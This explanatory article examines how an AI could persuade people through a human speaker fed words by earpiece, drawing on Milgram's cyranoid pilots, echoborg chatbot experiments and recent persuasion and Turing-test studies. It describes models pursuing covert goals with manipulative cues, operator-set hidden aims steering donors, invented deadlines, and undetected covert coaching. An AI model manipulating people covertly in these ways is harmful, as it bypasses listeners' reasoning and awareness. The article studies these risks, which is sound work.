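# Measuring AI persuasion delivered through a human speaker

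## What does it mean for an AI to persuade through a person?

An artificial intelligence (AI) can influence someone it never talks to. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, gives words or advice to one person, who passes them on to somebody else, and that listener may then believe or do something different. People have long done this for one another, as when speechwriters write for politicians or playwrights write for actors. But a script runs one way only, as Gillespie and Corti observe in *The Body That Speaks* (2016), and cannot adapt to a live exchange, whereas a language model can if it follows the conversation as it happens.

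In most research on AI persuasion, the model converses directly with its target, usually by text. Few experiments have tested a modern language model persuading through a live human speaker, so conclusions about that case rely on related evidence, including experiments with hidden human prompters and older chatbots, and studies of AI writing aids.

### Source, relay and listener

Suppose a fundraiser for a children's hospital is having coffee with a possible donor. A language model hears their conversation and sends him suggestions through an earpiece. The model is the *source*, the person or AI that produces the words or advice. The fundraiser is the *relay*, who passes them on. The donor is the *listener*, whose beliefs or actions may change. The incentive to use AI this way is clear. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, warn that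 campaigns, lobbying firms and fundraising drives with the most capable AI could prevail over rivals who have stronger cases or more talented advocates.

The sociologist Erving Goffman divided the speaker into three roles. The *animator* voices the words, the *author* chooses them, and the *principal* is the party committed to what they say. *Participation* (Goodwin and Goodwin, 2004) illustrates these roles with a press secretary, a speechwriter and a head of state. When a hospital fundraiser talks to a donor using a model's suggestions, the fundraiser is the animator and the model is at least part author. The principal is the hospital if the suggestions serve the hospital, but it may be someone else if the company that runs the model has given it other instructions. The donor sees only the fundraiser talking, and has little reason to suspect that a model chose some of the words or that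 they may serve someone other than the hospital.

### From word for word to advice beforehand

Relays differ in how much of the source's wording they keep. Suppose the model writes, "The ward turned away forty children last winter because it had no beds."

A fundraiser who repeats a sentence aloud as he hears it in his ear is *speech shadowing*. Practised shadowers run about a quarter of a second behind, or roughly one syllable, according to Gillespie and Corti. The psychologist Stanley Milgram called a person who shadows a hidden source's words a *cyranoid*, and a cyranoid whose source is a computer program is an *echoborg*. The source supplies the words and grammar, but the person relaying them supplies the gaze, gesture, posture and some of the speaking style, so Gillespie and Corti treat the result as a hybrid.

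In a looser relay, the fundraiser paraphrases the model's line as "They were sending kids home last winter, dozens of them," which keeps the claim but drops the figure. The model can also give only a hint through the earpiece, such as "mention the beds", and the fundraiser builds the sentence himself. Milgram imagined something close to this, a speaker who takes suggestions from several experts and uses them selectively. Or the model can give all its help beforehand, with no earpiece on the day. The previous evening, it reads the donor's giving history and advises the fundraiser to talk about the children's ward and let her name a sum first.

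*AI-Mediated Communication* (Hancock, Naaman and Levy, 2020) proposes several scales for describing AI help between people, including magnitude and autonomy. *Magnitude* is how much of the message the AI changes, from a corrected spelling to a whole new text. *Autonomy* is how far the AI acts without the sender's supervision. Gmail's suggested replies are high in magnitude but low in autonomy, because the AI writes the entire message but the user picks one, edits it or ignores them all. A shadower who repeats everything gives up that choice. *Amplifying Minority Voices* (2025), a paper on AI in group decisions, draws a similar distinction between people who request and relay AI-generated content and people who share only selected insights.

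Some researchers would count only part of this range as AI persuasion. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, include text that one person can use verbatim on another and leave out general information about how to persuade. Their rule clearly covers the sentence about forty children and excludes a lecture on donor psychology. "Mention the beds" and advice written for this one donor fall somewhere in between. An evaluation that applied the rule strictly would miss any influence those two kinds of help have.

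### What the relay knows

The same earpiece and the same sentence can belong to quite different situations, depending on what the fundraiser knows.

The speaker may be a willing accomplice who knowingly shares the AI's aim. An accomplice can also push the model to be more manipulative. Shah, Kartik and Karkar (2026), in *Capability Is Not Propensity*, asked seven models to write two-minute statements for one side of a local dispute, such as a bike-lane redesign. When the request changed to the sharpest framing, with brief caveats and less room for the opposition, ratings of manipulative help rose by an average of 1.17 points on a five-point scale. The pilot was small, with ten invented scenarios and a language model as judge, and nobody delivered the statements to an audience. It is still relevant because the statements were written for a person to use on other people.

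A different fundraiser wants help but does not know that the AI has an aim of its own. The operator may have instructed the model to steer gifts toward one fund, or training may have left it with a tendency to do so. "Aim" here does not imply an inner life. The fundraiser takes the AI's advice for ordinary coaching, repeats it in good faith, and moves the donor toward a goal that neither of them knows about.

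The AI may also have convinced the speaker himself before he meets the donor. After a month of conversations with it, he believes that a particular fund is the best use of anyone's money, and he recommends it sincerely, without an earpiece or a script. A search of the room would find no sign of the AI because it influenced him earlier.

People can gradually shift from one of these positions to another while they work. Jakesch and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, gave people a writing assistant that favoured one side of a question. Those writers were more likely than an unassisted control group to take that side in a simulated social media post, and their opinions also differed from the control group's in a later survey. Williams-Ceci and colleagues, in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, found a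 similar shift in two experiments with 2,582 people. These results concern the writers and don't show how their posts would have affected readers.

### Persuasion and manipulation

*Persuasion* is any influence aimed at changing a person's beliefs or behaviour, whether by fair or unfair means. *Manipulation* is persuasion that bypasses or weakens the target's reasoning, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) contrasts manipulation with rational persuasion, which offers relevant facts and sound reasons and lets the person weigh them. Real conversations mix the two. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who cites proven health benefits and also shames the client's body.

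Other definitions are based on awareness. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal without that person's full awareness or understanding. Suppose that every word the fundraiser relays is true and relevant. The donor has then been rationally persuaded, according to the definition based on reasoning. Whether she has been manipulated under the awareness definition depends on whether she only has to be aware of the argument, which she hears, or also has to know that a machine is choosing it. Neither definition therefore settles how to classify *covert coaching*, meaning live help to a speaker that the listener does not know about.

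Researchers can judge manipulation by its process, meaning the method used, or by its outcome. If the fundraiser, at the model's prompting, tells the donor that an offer of matching funds ends tonight when it does not, the process is manipulative even if the donor is unmoved and gives nothing. Judging the outcome means checking whether the donor's beliefs or behaviour changed for the worse. Akbulut and colleagues hold that manipulation always does harm as a process, because it disregards a person's capacity to deliberate. Whether it also does harm as an outcome depends on whether the attempt succeeds and whether the change runs against the person's interest.

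Judging persuasion by its process has practical advantages. A developer can inspect a model's messages before release, whereas measuring outcomes requires human participants, whom researchers cannot ethically expose to real harm. However, some influence that bypasses reasoning looks benign. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll et al., 2023) gives the example of organ donation forms, where making registration the default greatly raises the number of donors because people tend to leave defaults alone. Harm is also hard to determine. One definition the paper discusses counts a person as harmed overall only if she would have been better off had the action never happened, and nobody can observe what would have happened. Applying this definition to the fundraiser's donor would require knowing what she would have given, and how she would have felt about it, if the fundraiser had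 come without the model.

When a person relays a model's suggestions, a researcher has to judge both what the model sends and what the person says. The model may send a suggestion without manipulation, and the fundraiser may then add an appeal to guilt. Or the model may send the false deadline, and the fundraiser may leave it out because they are embarrassed by it.

### Why the influence is hard to measure

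Influence is difficult to measure even when the AI talks directly to its target. In the talk *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, Anna Gausen defines it as an AI convincing a human to do, believe or feel something they otherwise would not. Gausen works at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. A coding benchmark can score the model's answer alone, but influence also depends on who the person is, how long the exchange lasts and the setting, so Gausen's team regards randomised trials with human participants as the gold standard.

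In a relay, the model has to influence two people. The donor hears a suggestion only if the fundraiser accepts it, and he may find a line too sentimental even though it would move her. If he drops the line and she gives nothing, we learn little about how well it would have worked. He can also change the message, as when he changed "forty" to "dozens", so a transcript of what the model sent may not match what the donor heard.

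The donor also attributes the words to the fundraiser and weighs them by his manner and reputation. Hancock and colleagues noted that senders often do not disclose an AI's part in a message, and that recipients presumably take the message as the sender's own. They also noted that readers kept blaming writers for spelling mistakes even with spellcheckers in use. But attribution can change, as in an early study they cite, where people whose conversations had gone badly held their partners less responsible when the exchange had involved AI-suggested replies.

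The *relay uplift* is how much more a relay persuades with the AI's help than without it, measured here by comparing fundraisers with and without the model. Suppose donors give $60 on average to unaided fundraisers and $75 to coached ones. The uplift is $15, but this is a net figure. Better arguments might have added $25 while awkward pauses reduced donations by $10. Or the words might have had no effect, and the coached fundraisers could have raised more because they sounded surer of themselves.

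### Capability and tendency

A *capability* is what an AI can do when told to persuade, and a *tendency*, which many papers call a propensity, is what it does unprompted. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system with high communication skills that is less likely to succeed at persuasion tasks because it has little tendency to manipulate. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) also separates out willingness, which is whether a model complies when asked to persuade. Told to argue for false claims, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol corrected the claim instead in 64% of its paragraphs. When it did argue as told, it convinced a simulated listener 91% of the time, against a median of 63% across the fifteen models. Its overall score therefore understates how persuasive it is when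 it complies. Akbulut and colleagues report Google DeepMind experiments in which a model used manipulative cues in 30.3% of its responses when told to use them and in 8.8% when it had only a covert goal. Even the 8.8% doesn't strictly measure a tendency, because the researchers supplied the goal. At the coffee table, telling the model to get the largest gift it can would test its capability. To test its tendency, the fundraiser would ask only for help in following the conversation, and researchers would check whether the model's suggestions still put pressure on the donor.

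## Do listeners notice that someone else is supplying the words?

A donor who cannot see where a fundraiser's words come from might still notice a misplaced pause or a phrase that does not sound like the fundraiser. Psychologists have tested whether listeners notice when another person secretly supplies a speaker's words, and hardly any listeners realized this was happening. But there have been few such tests, and the listeners had little reason to be suspicious.

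### Milgram's pilots

Milgram first tried the earpiece in November 1977 with graduate students on his mass media course at the City University of New York. The students took turns as source, relay and listener, and all knew about the arrangement. Corti (2015), in *Developing the cyranoid method of mediated interpersonal communication*, and Holmes and Pick (2019), in *Voices off*, used Milgram's papers at Yale University to reconstruct the work that followed.

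A film from that December shows Milgram in a side room, feeding lines to a man who is talking with a young woman. After several minutes, Milgram starts swapping in his assistants to supply the lines. The woman carries on as if nothing had changed. Corti's impression from the film is that she thought she was talking to one consistent person throughout, but this is an informal judgment of a single conversation. In another clip, the relay tells her listener that she is repeating someone else's words. The listener refuses to believe it, so the relay shows her the radio and hands her the earpiece.

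By 1981 Milgram was filming ten-minute conversations between strangers. After their own session, some listeners learned to shadow in a few minutes and became the relay for the next one. Relays did not always speak smoothly. One, trying to repeat that Plato was a great philosopher, called him a great "falafeler". Holmes and Pick describe another whose speech became clipped and slow, with an odd rhythm, quite unlike the way she had talked with Milgram earlier that day, but her listeners gave no sign of noticing.

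Milgram ran two larger pilots in 1983 and 1984. In one, 20 adults each talked with one of four relays about personal matters and politics, mainly nuclear disarmament. The relays ranged from a 16-year-old schoolboy to a 32-year-old graduate student, and Milgram supplied the words for all of them. Afterwards, the listeners marked statements about their partner as true or false. None marked as true the statement that their partner had been receiving radio messages and repeating them.

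Holmes and Pick found in Milgram's records that eight of the 20 participants had some suspicion that their partner was a stooge of the experimenters and not a fellow volunteer, which Milgram left out when he presented this result. They were right about that but did not guess that the partner was being prompted by radio, so "nobody noticed" is true only of the radio. We cannot tell whether the earpiece caused the suspicion, because Milgram had no comparison group talking to unprompted partners, and people who sign up for psychology experiments may suspect stooges anyway.

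For the other pilot, Milgram hired two boys from an acting school, aged 11 and 12, and asked panels of up to six high school teachers to interview them and judge their intelligence. Each panel met both boys, one speaking for himself and the other repeating Milgram's words, and the boys alternated between the two roles. Milgram then told the teachers that the interviews had a very unusual feature and asked them to name it. No teacher came close, although one had spotted an earpiece and concluded that the boy might be hard of hearing.

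The teachers rated Jason, an 11-year-old, higher when Milgram supplied his answers, though the gain was smaller than one might expect given that the words were a professor's. In art, they placed him at eighth-grade level when he spoke for himself and at twelfth-grade level when he spoke for Milgram. In social studies, which is much closer to Milgram's own field, he rose only from ninth grade to tenth. Milgram also said the boy gained at least two years in every subject, but his own social studies figure contradicts this. Milgram blamed the questions. He had hoped the teachers would ask about Freud or Wittgenstein, but some of them "stuck to fractions and parts of speech".

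Milgram published none of this. The US National Science Foundation rejected his request for $200,000 in 1979, and rejected it again when he resubmitted it with minor changes. Reviewers thought he had a technique and was looking for a use for it. He prepared one public talk, for the American Psychological Association's convention in August 1984, but was too ill to travel and sent a tape. He died that December, and a transcript appeared in a collection of his essays eight years later. Corti, who is sympathetic to the project, concludes that Milgram gathered a lot of data, analysed very little of it and drew his conclusions largely by instinct.

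### Ten minutes with a stranger

Three decades after the pilots, Corti and Gillespie (2014) reported the first systematic experiments in *Revisiting Milgram's cyranoid method*. They had 40 adults each talk for ten minutes with a 26-year-old man, whom they passed off as another volunteer. With 20 participants, assigned at random, he spoke for himself. With the other 20, he repeated the words of a 23-year-old woman who followed the conversation on a video screen in a soundproof room next door. He heard her through a small flesh-coloured earpiece linked to a radio receiver in his pocket. The pair could talk about whatever they liked, which made a memorised script implausible.

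Afterwards the participants agreed or disagreed with three statements: that their partner spoke his own thoughts, that he gave scripted responses, and that he was receiving radio messages and repeating them. They also wrote a short description of him. Then, before revealing the set-up, a researcher asked each of them whether anything about the man's speech or behaviour had seemed unusual.

Nobody in either group agreed with the statement about radio messages. Of the 20 people who had met the man speaking freely, 19 agreed that he spoke his own thoughts, as did 17 of the 20 who had heard the woman's words. But three people thought he was following a script when he was speaking freely, and only one thought so when he was shadowing. None of these differences was statistically significant, and nobody voiced a suspicion in the interview.

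The three people who suspected a script where there was none show that listeners sometimes doubt an ordinary speaker, so a count of suspicious listeners means little without a comparison group. Zero detections among 20 people also doesn't rule out that some listeners can spot a prompted speaker. If one listener in ten could do so reliably, a random group of 20 would still include no such listener about 12% of the time.

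### A boy and a professor change places

Corti and Gillespie then tested a much less likely pair, a 12-year-old actor and a 37-year-old professor of social psychology. Each gave interviews both speaking for himself and repeating what the other said to him through the earpiece, which made four versions of an interviewee called Stanley. Seventy-two adults, in panels of three to five, questioned one version each for 20 minutes, so 18 people met each Stanley. The researchers asked them to find out what he was like and what he knew about science, literature and politics, and told them not to talk among themselves.

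The panellists then responded to the same three statements at separate desks. In each of the four groups, one of the 18 people agreed that Stanley was repeating radio messages. Agreement was therefore equally common whether or not he had a prompter, with two people out of 36 agreeing in each case. Answers to the other two statements did not differ significantly either. A few people wondered whether he had prepared his answers, but none felt strongly about it, and no one in the 16 interviews questioned whether he was speaking for himself.

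The researchers also measured how the panels treated Stanley and what they thought of him. Coders who did not know which group a passage came from rated the difficulty of each question and the sophistication of each answer from 1 to 5. Coders also read the panellists' written descriptions and scored seven traits, giving +1 for a remark such as "intelligent", −1 for its opposite and 0 if the writer had not mentioned the trait. The averages for the main measures were these:

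| Whom the panel saw | Whose words he spoke | Words per turn | Difficulty of questions | Sophistication of answers | Intelligence | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professor | His own | 72.1 | 2.91 | 3.68 | +0.77 | +0.35 |
| Boy | The professor's | 17.3 | 2.63 | 2.74 | +0.94 | +0.59 |
| Professor | The boy's | 15.3 | 2.64 | 1.84 | −0.37 | −0.26 |
| Boy | His own | 13.0 | 2.04 | 1.70 | +0.68 | +0.21 |

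The boy's words give the clearest comparison. His answers were about equally long and sophisticated whether a boy or a man spoke them, but the panellists thought the speaker bright when they saw a boy and dim when they saw a man. They also found the man with the boy's words significantly less confident, mature, outgoing, friendly and opinionated. Only honesty showed no significant difference. One panellist found the boy smart, "at the same level I would expect of his age". Another wrote that the man "does not have the capability of thinking critically". The panellists seem to have judged the answers against what they expected from the person they saw.

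It is harder to tell how the panellists judged the professor's words when the boy spoke them, because the professor did not say the same things through him. The boy found long, complicated speech hard to shadow, so the professor kept his turns to about a quarter of their usual length, and the coders rated the shorter answers as less sophisticated. The panellists still thought the boy at least as intelligent as they had thought the professor (the small difference in his favour could be chance), and they praised his maturity significantly more. Some of that may come from the scoring, which depends on what people choose to mention, and few people would think to call a 37-year-old mature. One panellist, unaware that the professor was supplying the words, was impressed by the boy's vocabulary but unsure whether he understood it.

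The panels' questions did not fully match their written opinions. When the boy spoke the professor's words, the panels asked him harder questions than when he spoke for himself. But when the professor spoke the boy's words, they did not ask him significantly easier questions than when he spoke for himself. Corti and Gillespie suggest that people may have felt it would be condescending to ask a grown man a child's questions. The panellists treated him as a capable adult to his face, then wrote harshly about him in private. A donor could likewise listen politely to a pitch she finds weak.

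This evidence comes from only one boy and one man. The trait comparisons also treat the 18 people in each group as independent, although they sat in only four panels and heard the same answers as the others in their panel. Still, the drop in the ratings of the boy's words is very large. If the pattern holds for other speakers, a model cannot write a line that sounds equally impressive from everyone. A simple remark about hospital budgets might sound astute from a student volunteer but shallow from the hospital's finance director.

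### Why listeners miss it

Corti and Gillespie explain the cyranic illusion mainly by our assumption that the words a person speaks are their own. Conversation would hardly work if we kept questioning this with everyone we met. Corti also cites a finding from social psychology that people tend to attribute events to whatever stands out most, which in a conversation is the person talking.

The relay's skill also matters. Gillespie and Corti attribute much of the illusion's strength to speech shadowing itself, which gives listeners few clues. Shadowers unintentionally copy some of the source's stress and intonation, so the words don't sound flat. According to Corti, repeating speech also appears to bypass much of the work of deciding what to say, which leaves a practised shadower free to attend to his face and hands. *A truly human interface* (2015), Corti and Gillespie's report on relays who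 speak for chatbots, notes that people can shadow while doing other tasks. After several hundred shadowed conversations, the pair's most experienced shadowers said they could shadow easily for long stretches.

The boy's trouble with long sentences and the remark about Plato suggest that the skill has limits. The short delay can matter too. Gillespie and Corti point out that a pause before a thoughtful answer means something different from a pause when two people ought to be laughing together. A relay's gestures can also clash with words he did not plan, so he may seem odd or insincere even to a listener who doesn't suspect a prompter.

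Holmes and Pick raise the possibility that there is no illusion in any strong sense. Perhaps listeners simply never think of a hidden radio, because hardly anyone they meet is wearing one. Milgram's eight suspicious listeners fit this reading well, since they suspected the kind of trick that psychologists were known to play rather than one nobody had heard of.

Telling listeners that someone else may be supplying the words should help them notice a good deal more often if they miss the source only because it doesn't occur to them, but it may not help if they experience the speaker as the author. The evidence is thin and mixed. At an art event that Corti describes, some relays wore a large hat with visible cameras and microphones and did not hide what they were doing, yet visitors still found it hard to accept that they were talking to somebody else. Similarly, the listener in Milgram's film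 would not believe the relay's own confession.

Andrea Martin, one of Milgram's students, got a different result in her master's thesis. She showed people a video of a man giving typically liberal or typically conservative answers and told some of them that he was only repeating another person's words. She expected these viewers to take the views for his own anyway, but her results did not support this. Her participants watched a recording rather than talking to the man, so her results may not conflict with the other observations. The question is more pressing now that many people have heard of earpieces and AI assistants, and Corti and Gillespie's later experiments with chatbots as sources included listeners they had warned.

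### How far the results carry

The listeners in these laboratory experiments were meeting strangers. *Discover's Cyranoids*, a magazine commentary on the 2014 experiments, asked whether friends and family would notice if someone they knew began to speak another person's words. None of these studies tested this. The closest case was the art event, where some visitors supplied words to a stranger who was talking to the visitors' friends, and the friends did not notice. But those friends knew the person supplying the words, not the speaker. A donor who has known a fundraiser for years is in the opposite position, and she can compare a model's lines with his usual vocabulary and jokes. Gillespie and Corti have proposed testing both arrangements with romantic partners to see how long they would take to notice.

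The conversations were also short, and very little depended on them. Someone who talks for ten minutes about a topic of his choice doesn't have to remember next month what he said, but a fundraiser may meet the same donor again without the earpiece and forget a promise the model made through him. The participants also had nothing to lose by trusting the wrong person. Someone about to sign a large cheque or a judge watching a witness listens more critically, and may have a particular reason to wonder whether someone is prompting the speaker.

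The relays had advantages that an ordinary speaker might lack. Corti and Gillespie's confederates rehearsed many times, and their sources could hear and see everything from a quiet room. All 20 people who heard a prompted speaker in the ten-minute conversations heard the same man, so we learn much more from the experiment about how listeners vary than about how relays do. Half of those listeners might have noticed a less skilled shadower.

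Both experiments used word-for-word shadowing. There is no sign that Milgram tested the looser kind of relay he had imagined. A fundraiser who works from hints would speak at his own pace and in his own style, which ought to make him harder to detect. But he would also have to think about what to say while listening to the earpiece, and listeners might notice. The shadowing experiments don't show which effect is larger.

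These studies measured whether listeners detected the source and what impression they formed of the speaker, but not whether they were persuaded. Nobody asked participants for their opinions before and after the conversation, and no relay tried to get them to do anything. Listeners may find a speaker more convincing if they rate him as intelligent, but they can also think a boy is remarkably clever without changing their minds about anything he says.

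Milgram planned to measure persuasion but never ran the study. His 1979 grant proposal included a test of whether a speaker persuaded audiences more when repeating a hidden expert's words or when speaking on his own. Corti objects that this changes two things at once, the expertise behind the words and the act of shadowing, so nobody could tell which had made the difference. That is a fair complaint about the design as a test of theory, but the design is still useful as a practical measurement. The difference in persuasion between the two speeches is the relay uplift, which is the net figure a campaign would want when deciding whether to use a hidden coach. One of the foundation's reviewers asked why the speaker couldn't memorise the expert's script instead. That is hard to answer for a lecture, which is what Milgram had in mind. A memorised script would work less well in a live conversation,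 because it can't anticipate what the listener will ask, but Milgram did not propose a conversation for this study.

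## Do listeners notice when the hidden source is a machine?

Corti and Gillespie later replaced the hidden person with a chatbot. *A truly human interface* reports three experiments in which some participants met a woman who repeated a chatbot's words, while others read the chatbot's replies on a screen. The chatbots often produced nonsense, and listeners could tell that something was wrong. But when a person spoke the nonsense, most attributed it to her character or motives and did not suspect a machine.

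### Listeners who knew a machine might be involved

The first experiment was a version of the Turing test, in which a judge converses with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Forty-one judges typed messages to two hidden partners for ten minutes. One partner was a volunteer in another room, who did not know this was a test. The other was Cleverbot, a chatbot that draws its replies from past conversations with people on the internet. Twenty-one judges read the replies as text. For the other 20, two women sat side by side facing the judge, and each spoke one partner's replies. These judges knew the women would say nothing of their own.

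All 21 judges who read the replies identified the human, and so did 18 of the 20 who heard them spoken, a difference small enough to be chance. But Cleverbot seemed more human when a woman spoke its lines. Its average rating rose from 2.14 in text to 4.05 aloud, on a scale from 1 (very mechanical) to 10 (very human-like). The volunteers' words scored 8.76 in text and 8.15 aloud, which is not a significant difference.

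In the second experiment, 58 people talked aloud with a single partner. The researchers told them that the partner was either passing on a chatbot's words or imitating a chatbot in their own words. The partner was always passing on Cleverbot's replies. Of the 30 people who read the replies on a screen, 11 thought their partner was imitating a chatbot, compared with 22 of the 28 who sat across from a woman.

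Of the 28 people in the face-to-face group, 79% got it wrong. The 95% interval (the range of true rates that fits the result reasonably well) runs from about 59% to 92%, so these listeners did worse than chance. The researchers had raised the possibility of a hidden source with everyone, so Holmes and Pick's suggestion that the idea never occurs to listeners cannot fully explain the result.

However, the participants did not know about the earpiece. A listener who sees no way for a chatbot's words to reach the woman can reasonably conclude that the words are her own. Someone who has heard of AI earbuds or smart glasses has less reason to think so.

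### Listeners who expected an ordinary conversation

The third experiment most closely resembles a donor meeting a secretly coached fundraiser. The researchers told 41 adults that the study was about how strangers talk when they first meet and that each would chat with another volunteer for ten minutes, but did not mention chatbots. Twenty participants met a 23-year-old woman with a hidden earpiece. The other 21 spoke aloud and read their partner's replies on a screen. In both groups, the partner's words came from Cleverbot or one of two prize-winning chatbots, Mitsuku and Rose. Before revealing the set-up, a researcher asked each participant about their partner and any suspicions.

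| | Read the replies on a screen (21 people) | Heard a woman speak them (20 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Felt they had talked to a computer or robot | 14 | 3 |
| Suspected acting or a script | 2 | 15 |
| Wrote that the study was about people and computers or robots | 7 | 2 |
| Average comfort (1 to 10) | 5.52 | 3.44 |
| Average human-likeness of the partner (1 to 10) | 2.95 | 2.70 |
| Average eeriness of the partner (1 to 10) | 6.19 | 6.00 |

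Two-thirds of the people who read the replies suspected a machine, compared with 15% of those who heard them from a person. The 95% intervals are wide, at about 43% to 85% for readers and 3% to 38% for listeners, but they do not overlap. The gap between the two true rates is probably between 20 and 70 percentage points. A study of this size can show that a human speaker makes a large difference, but not whether one listener in thirty or one in three would suspect a machine. The intervals also account only for variation among listeners. The same woman spoke in all 20 conversations, and a different speaker might have raised more or less suspicion.

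Fifteen of the 20 face-to-face participants suspected that the woman was acting or giving scripted answers, so it would be misleading to say that the chatbot passed unnoticed in the other 17 conversations. Only one of the 20 believed the stated purpose of the study. Seven thought the study was about how people cope with abnormal situations, four thought it was about talking to someone shy, and three about talking to someone with a disability such as autism or a speech impairment.

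Corti and Gillespie (2015), in *Offscreen and in the chair next to you*, counted the words that these participants used to describe their partner. The most common words for the woman were "awkward", "shy" and "introverted". People who had read the same chatbots' replies on a screen most often used "computer", "strange" and "robotic". Both groups noticed that the conversation was going badly, but those who met the woman attributed this to her personality, while those who used the screen attributed it to a computer.

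The face-to-face participants were also significantly less comfortable. The gap was about 2.6 points for Mitsuku and 2.7 for Rose, but there was no significant difference for Cleverbot. Only six or seven people met each chatbot in each form. The researchers think that participants expected more of a person sitting across from them, and felt awkward when she misunderstood them or strayed from the subject. These higher expectations might also explain why the woman scored no better than the screen for human-likeness, even though a human speaker had nearly doubled Cleverbot's rating in the Turing test. The Turing test judges knew they were rating a chatbot, whereas these participants thought they were rating a person.

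### Three kinds of suspicion

A listener can be suspicious without suspecting a machine. Suppose the donor notices that the fundraiser keeps changing the subject. She may find this odd and put it down to nerves. She may decide that the words are not his own, perhaps because the hospital gave him a script. Or she may conclude that a machine is writing what he says. Researchers who ask her only about machines will miss the first two suspicions, although either could make her distrust him.

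In the unprimed experiment, nearly all the face-to-face listeners seem to have found the conversation odd, and three in four suspected acting or a script, but only three people thought of a machine. The published count doesn't separate acting from a script, though an actor can invent her own lines and a script usually comes from someone else. According to Corti, the listeners who thought the speaker was behaving unnaturally did not suggest, even when he pressed them, that a third party was telling her what to say.

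The laboratory setting probably made participants more likely to think the speaker was acting, as it may have done in Milgram's pilot. A field test would avoid this problem. Corti considered, but did not run, one in which a chatbot would take coffee orders and make small talk through a barista on a university campus. Customers would have no reason to suspect an actor, but they would exchange only a few words with the barista, most of them predictable.

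Speech shadowing alone does not seem to have caused the suspicion, since nobody voiced any after the ten-minute conversations with a human source. The main differences in the chatbot conversations were that the replies often made no sense and that they arrived late.

### Listeners try harder with a person

Asking people whether they are suspicious may make them so, so evidence from how they behave during the conversation is useful. In *Co-constructing intersubjectivity with artificial conversational agents*, Corti and Gillespie (2016) studied how people deal with misunderstandings. They had 108 adults talk with Cleverbot for ten minutes, either through a woman with an earpiece or on a screen. In both settings, they told some participants beforehand that the words would come from a chatbot and told the others nothing.

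The researchers then counted how often participants asked their partner to clear something up, for instance by saying "What do you mean by that?" After any given reply from Cleverbot, the odds of such a request were 32% lower for people reading a screen than for people facing the woman, and 41% lower for people who knew about the chatbot than for people who did not. Participants who faced the woman and believed she was speaking for herself asked most often.

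These requests rarely helped, and on average Cleverbot cleared up only 22% of the misunderstandings that participants pointed out. Corti describes one listener who heard the woman say "Because they are birds" and replied, "I'm sorry?" She told him not to be. He asked what she meant, and she told him that he might be excused. When Cleverbot asked for clarification, participants gave it 84% of the time, and neither the screen nor knowing that they were talking to a chatbot made a significant difference. Participants were, however, less likely to ask a machine for clarification than to ask a person.

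This result suggests that unsuspecting listeners give a relay the benefit of the doubt and help keep the conversation going. Unlike Cleverbot, a language model can usually use that help, because it can rephrase a point that the listener says she hasn't understood. If a donor asks the fundraiser "What do you mean?", the model can make its case again, with some indication of what was unclear. The same donor might not ask if she knew that the words came from a machine. When Corti explained the deception to one participant who had unknowingly talked with the chatbot, she said that she would have "acted in a very different way" had she known.

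### Weak chatbots and slow replies

Mitsuku won the Loebner Prize, an annual Turing-test contest, in 2013, and Rose won it in 2014, so these were good chatbots for their time. But most chatbots of that period worked by matching patterns in the latest message to a stored reply, and they easily lost track of the conversation. One participant in the 2016 experiment asked about a strike on the London Underground and got an answer about "a celestial being". Cleverbot had no fixed identity, so the researchers supplied its answers to a few obvious questions so that it was always Kim, a psychology student from London.

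The participants also had to wait for replies. In the two experiments where they spoke aloud, speech recognition was too slow and inaccurate to use, so a researcher in the next room listened, typed their words into the chatbot and read its reply into the speaker's earpiece. The researchers timed a sample of conversations and found an average delay of about four to six seconds, depending on the chatbot. They did not test how much the delay contributed to the awkwardness. It probably mattered more face to face than it would in a text chat, where a few seconds' silence is normal.

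The chatbots also had help from the researcher in the next room, who could shorten a rambling question before typing it. Hearing a person read the reply aloud gave the shadower natural stress and intonation to copy. A fully automatic system would have to do both itself.

### Can people tell current models from humans?

Chatbots now write much more like people than they did in the 2015 experiment, when no judge who read Cleverbot's replies took it for the human. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had judges chat by text with a person and a machine side by side for five minutes. When instructed to adopt a human-like persona, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 passed for the human in 73% of its rounds and Meta's LLaMa-3.1 in 56%.

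The instructions mattered a great deal. GPT-4o, which had no persona, passed in only 21% of its rounds, about as often as ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s (23%). The persona was a nerdy, introverted student interested in internet culture. UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans* quotes Jones as saying that well-instructed models can show "the same tone, directness, humor and fallibility as humans". Making the persona introverted may also have helped. The echoborg listeners had called a chatbot's speaker shy to make sense of her replies, and judges who met this persona had that explanation from the start.

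*Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) reused 557 pairs of the longer conversations from this study to test whether software could outperform the human judges. The judges had identified the human in 55% of these pairs, with 69% accuracy when the machine had no persona and 40% when it had one. The accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 96% without a persona to 59% with one. GPTZero, a commercial detector that looks for statistical patterns in text, was right 89% of the time, and the persona hardly affected its accuracy. The models' text therefore still contained traces of its origin that people did not notice. Listeners must judge by ear, without such software, and a fundraiser who rephrases the model's suggestions would probably remove some of those traces.

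The judges in these tests knew that one of their partners was a machine, and they could ask trick questions to find out which. A donor doesn't know that a machine is involved and doesn't ask such questions. *GPT-4 is Judged More Human than Humans* (2025) suggests that this would make her less likely to notice. People who only read a transcript were less accurate than those who had questioned the partner themselves, and they did worse than chance overall. The donor falls between these two groups, because she takes part in the conversation but has no reason to test the speaker.

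Longer conversations do not reliably help people detect a machine either. Hager and colleagues found that human judges performed close to chance at most conversation lengths. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), readers got better at picking out genuine group discussions as the discussions grew longer, but only up to a point, and most of the differences between lengths were not significant.

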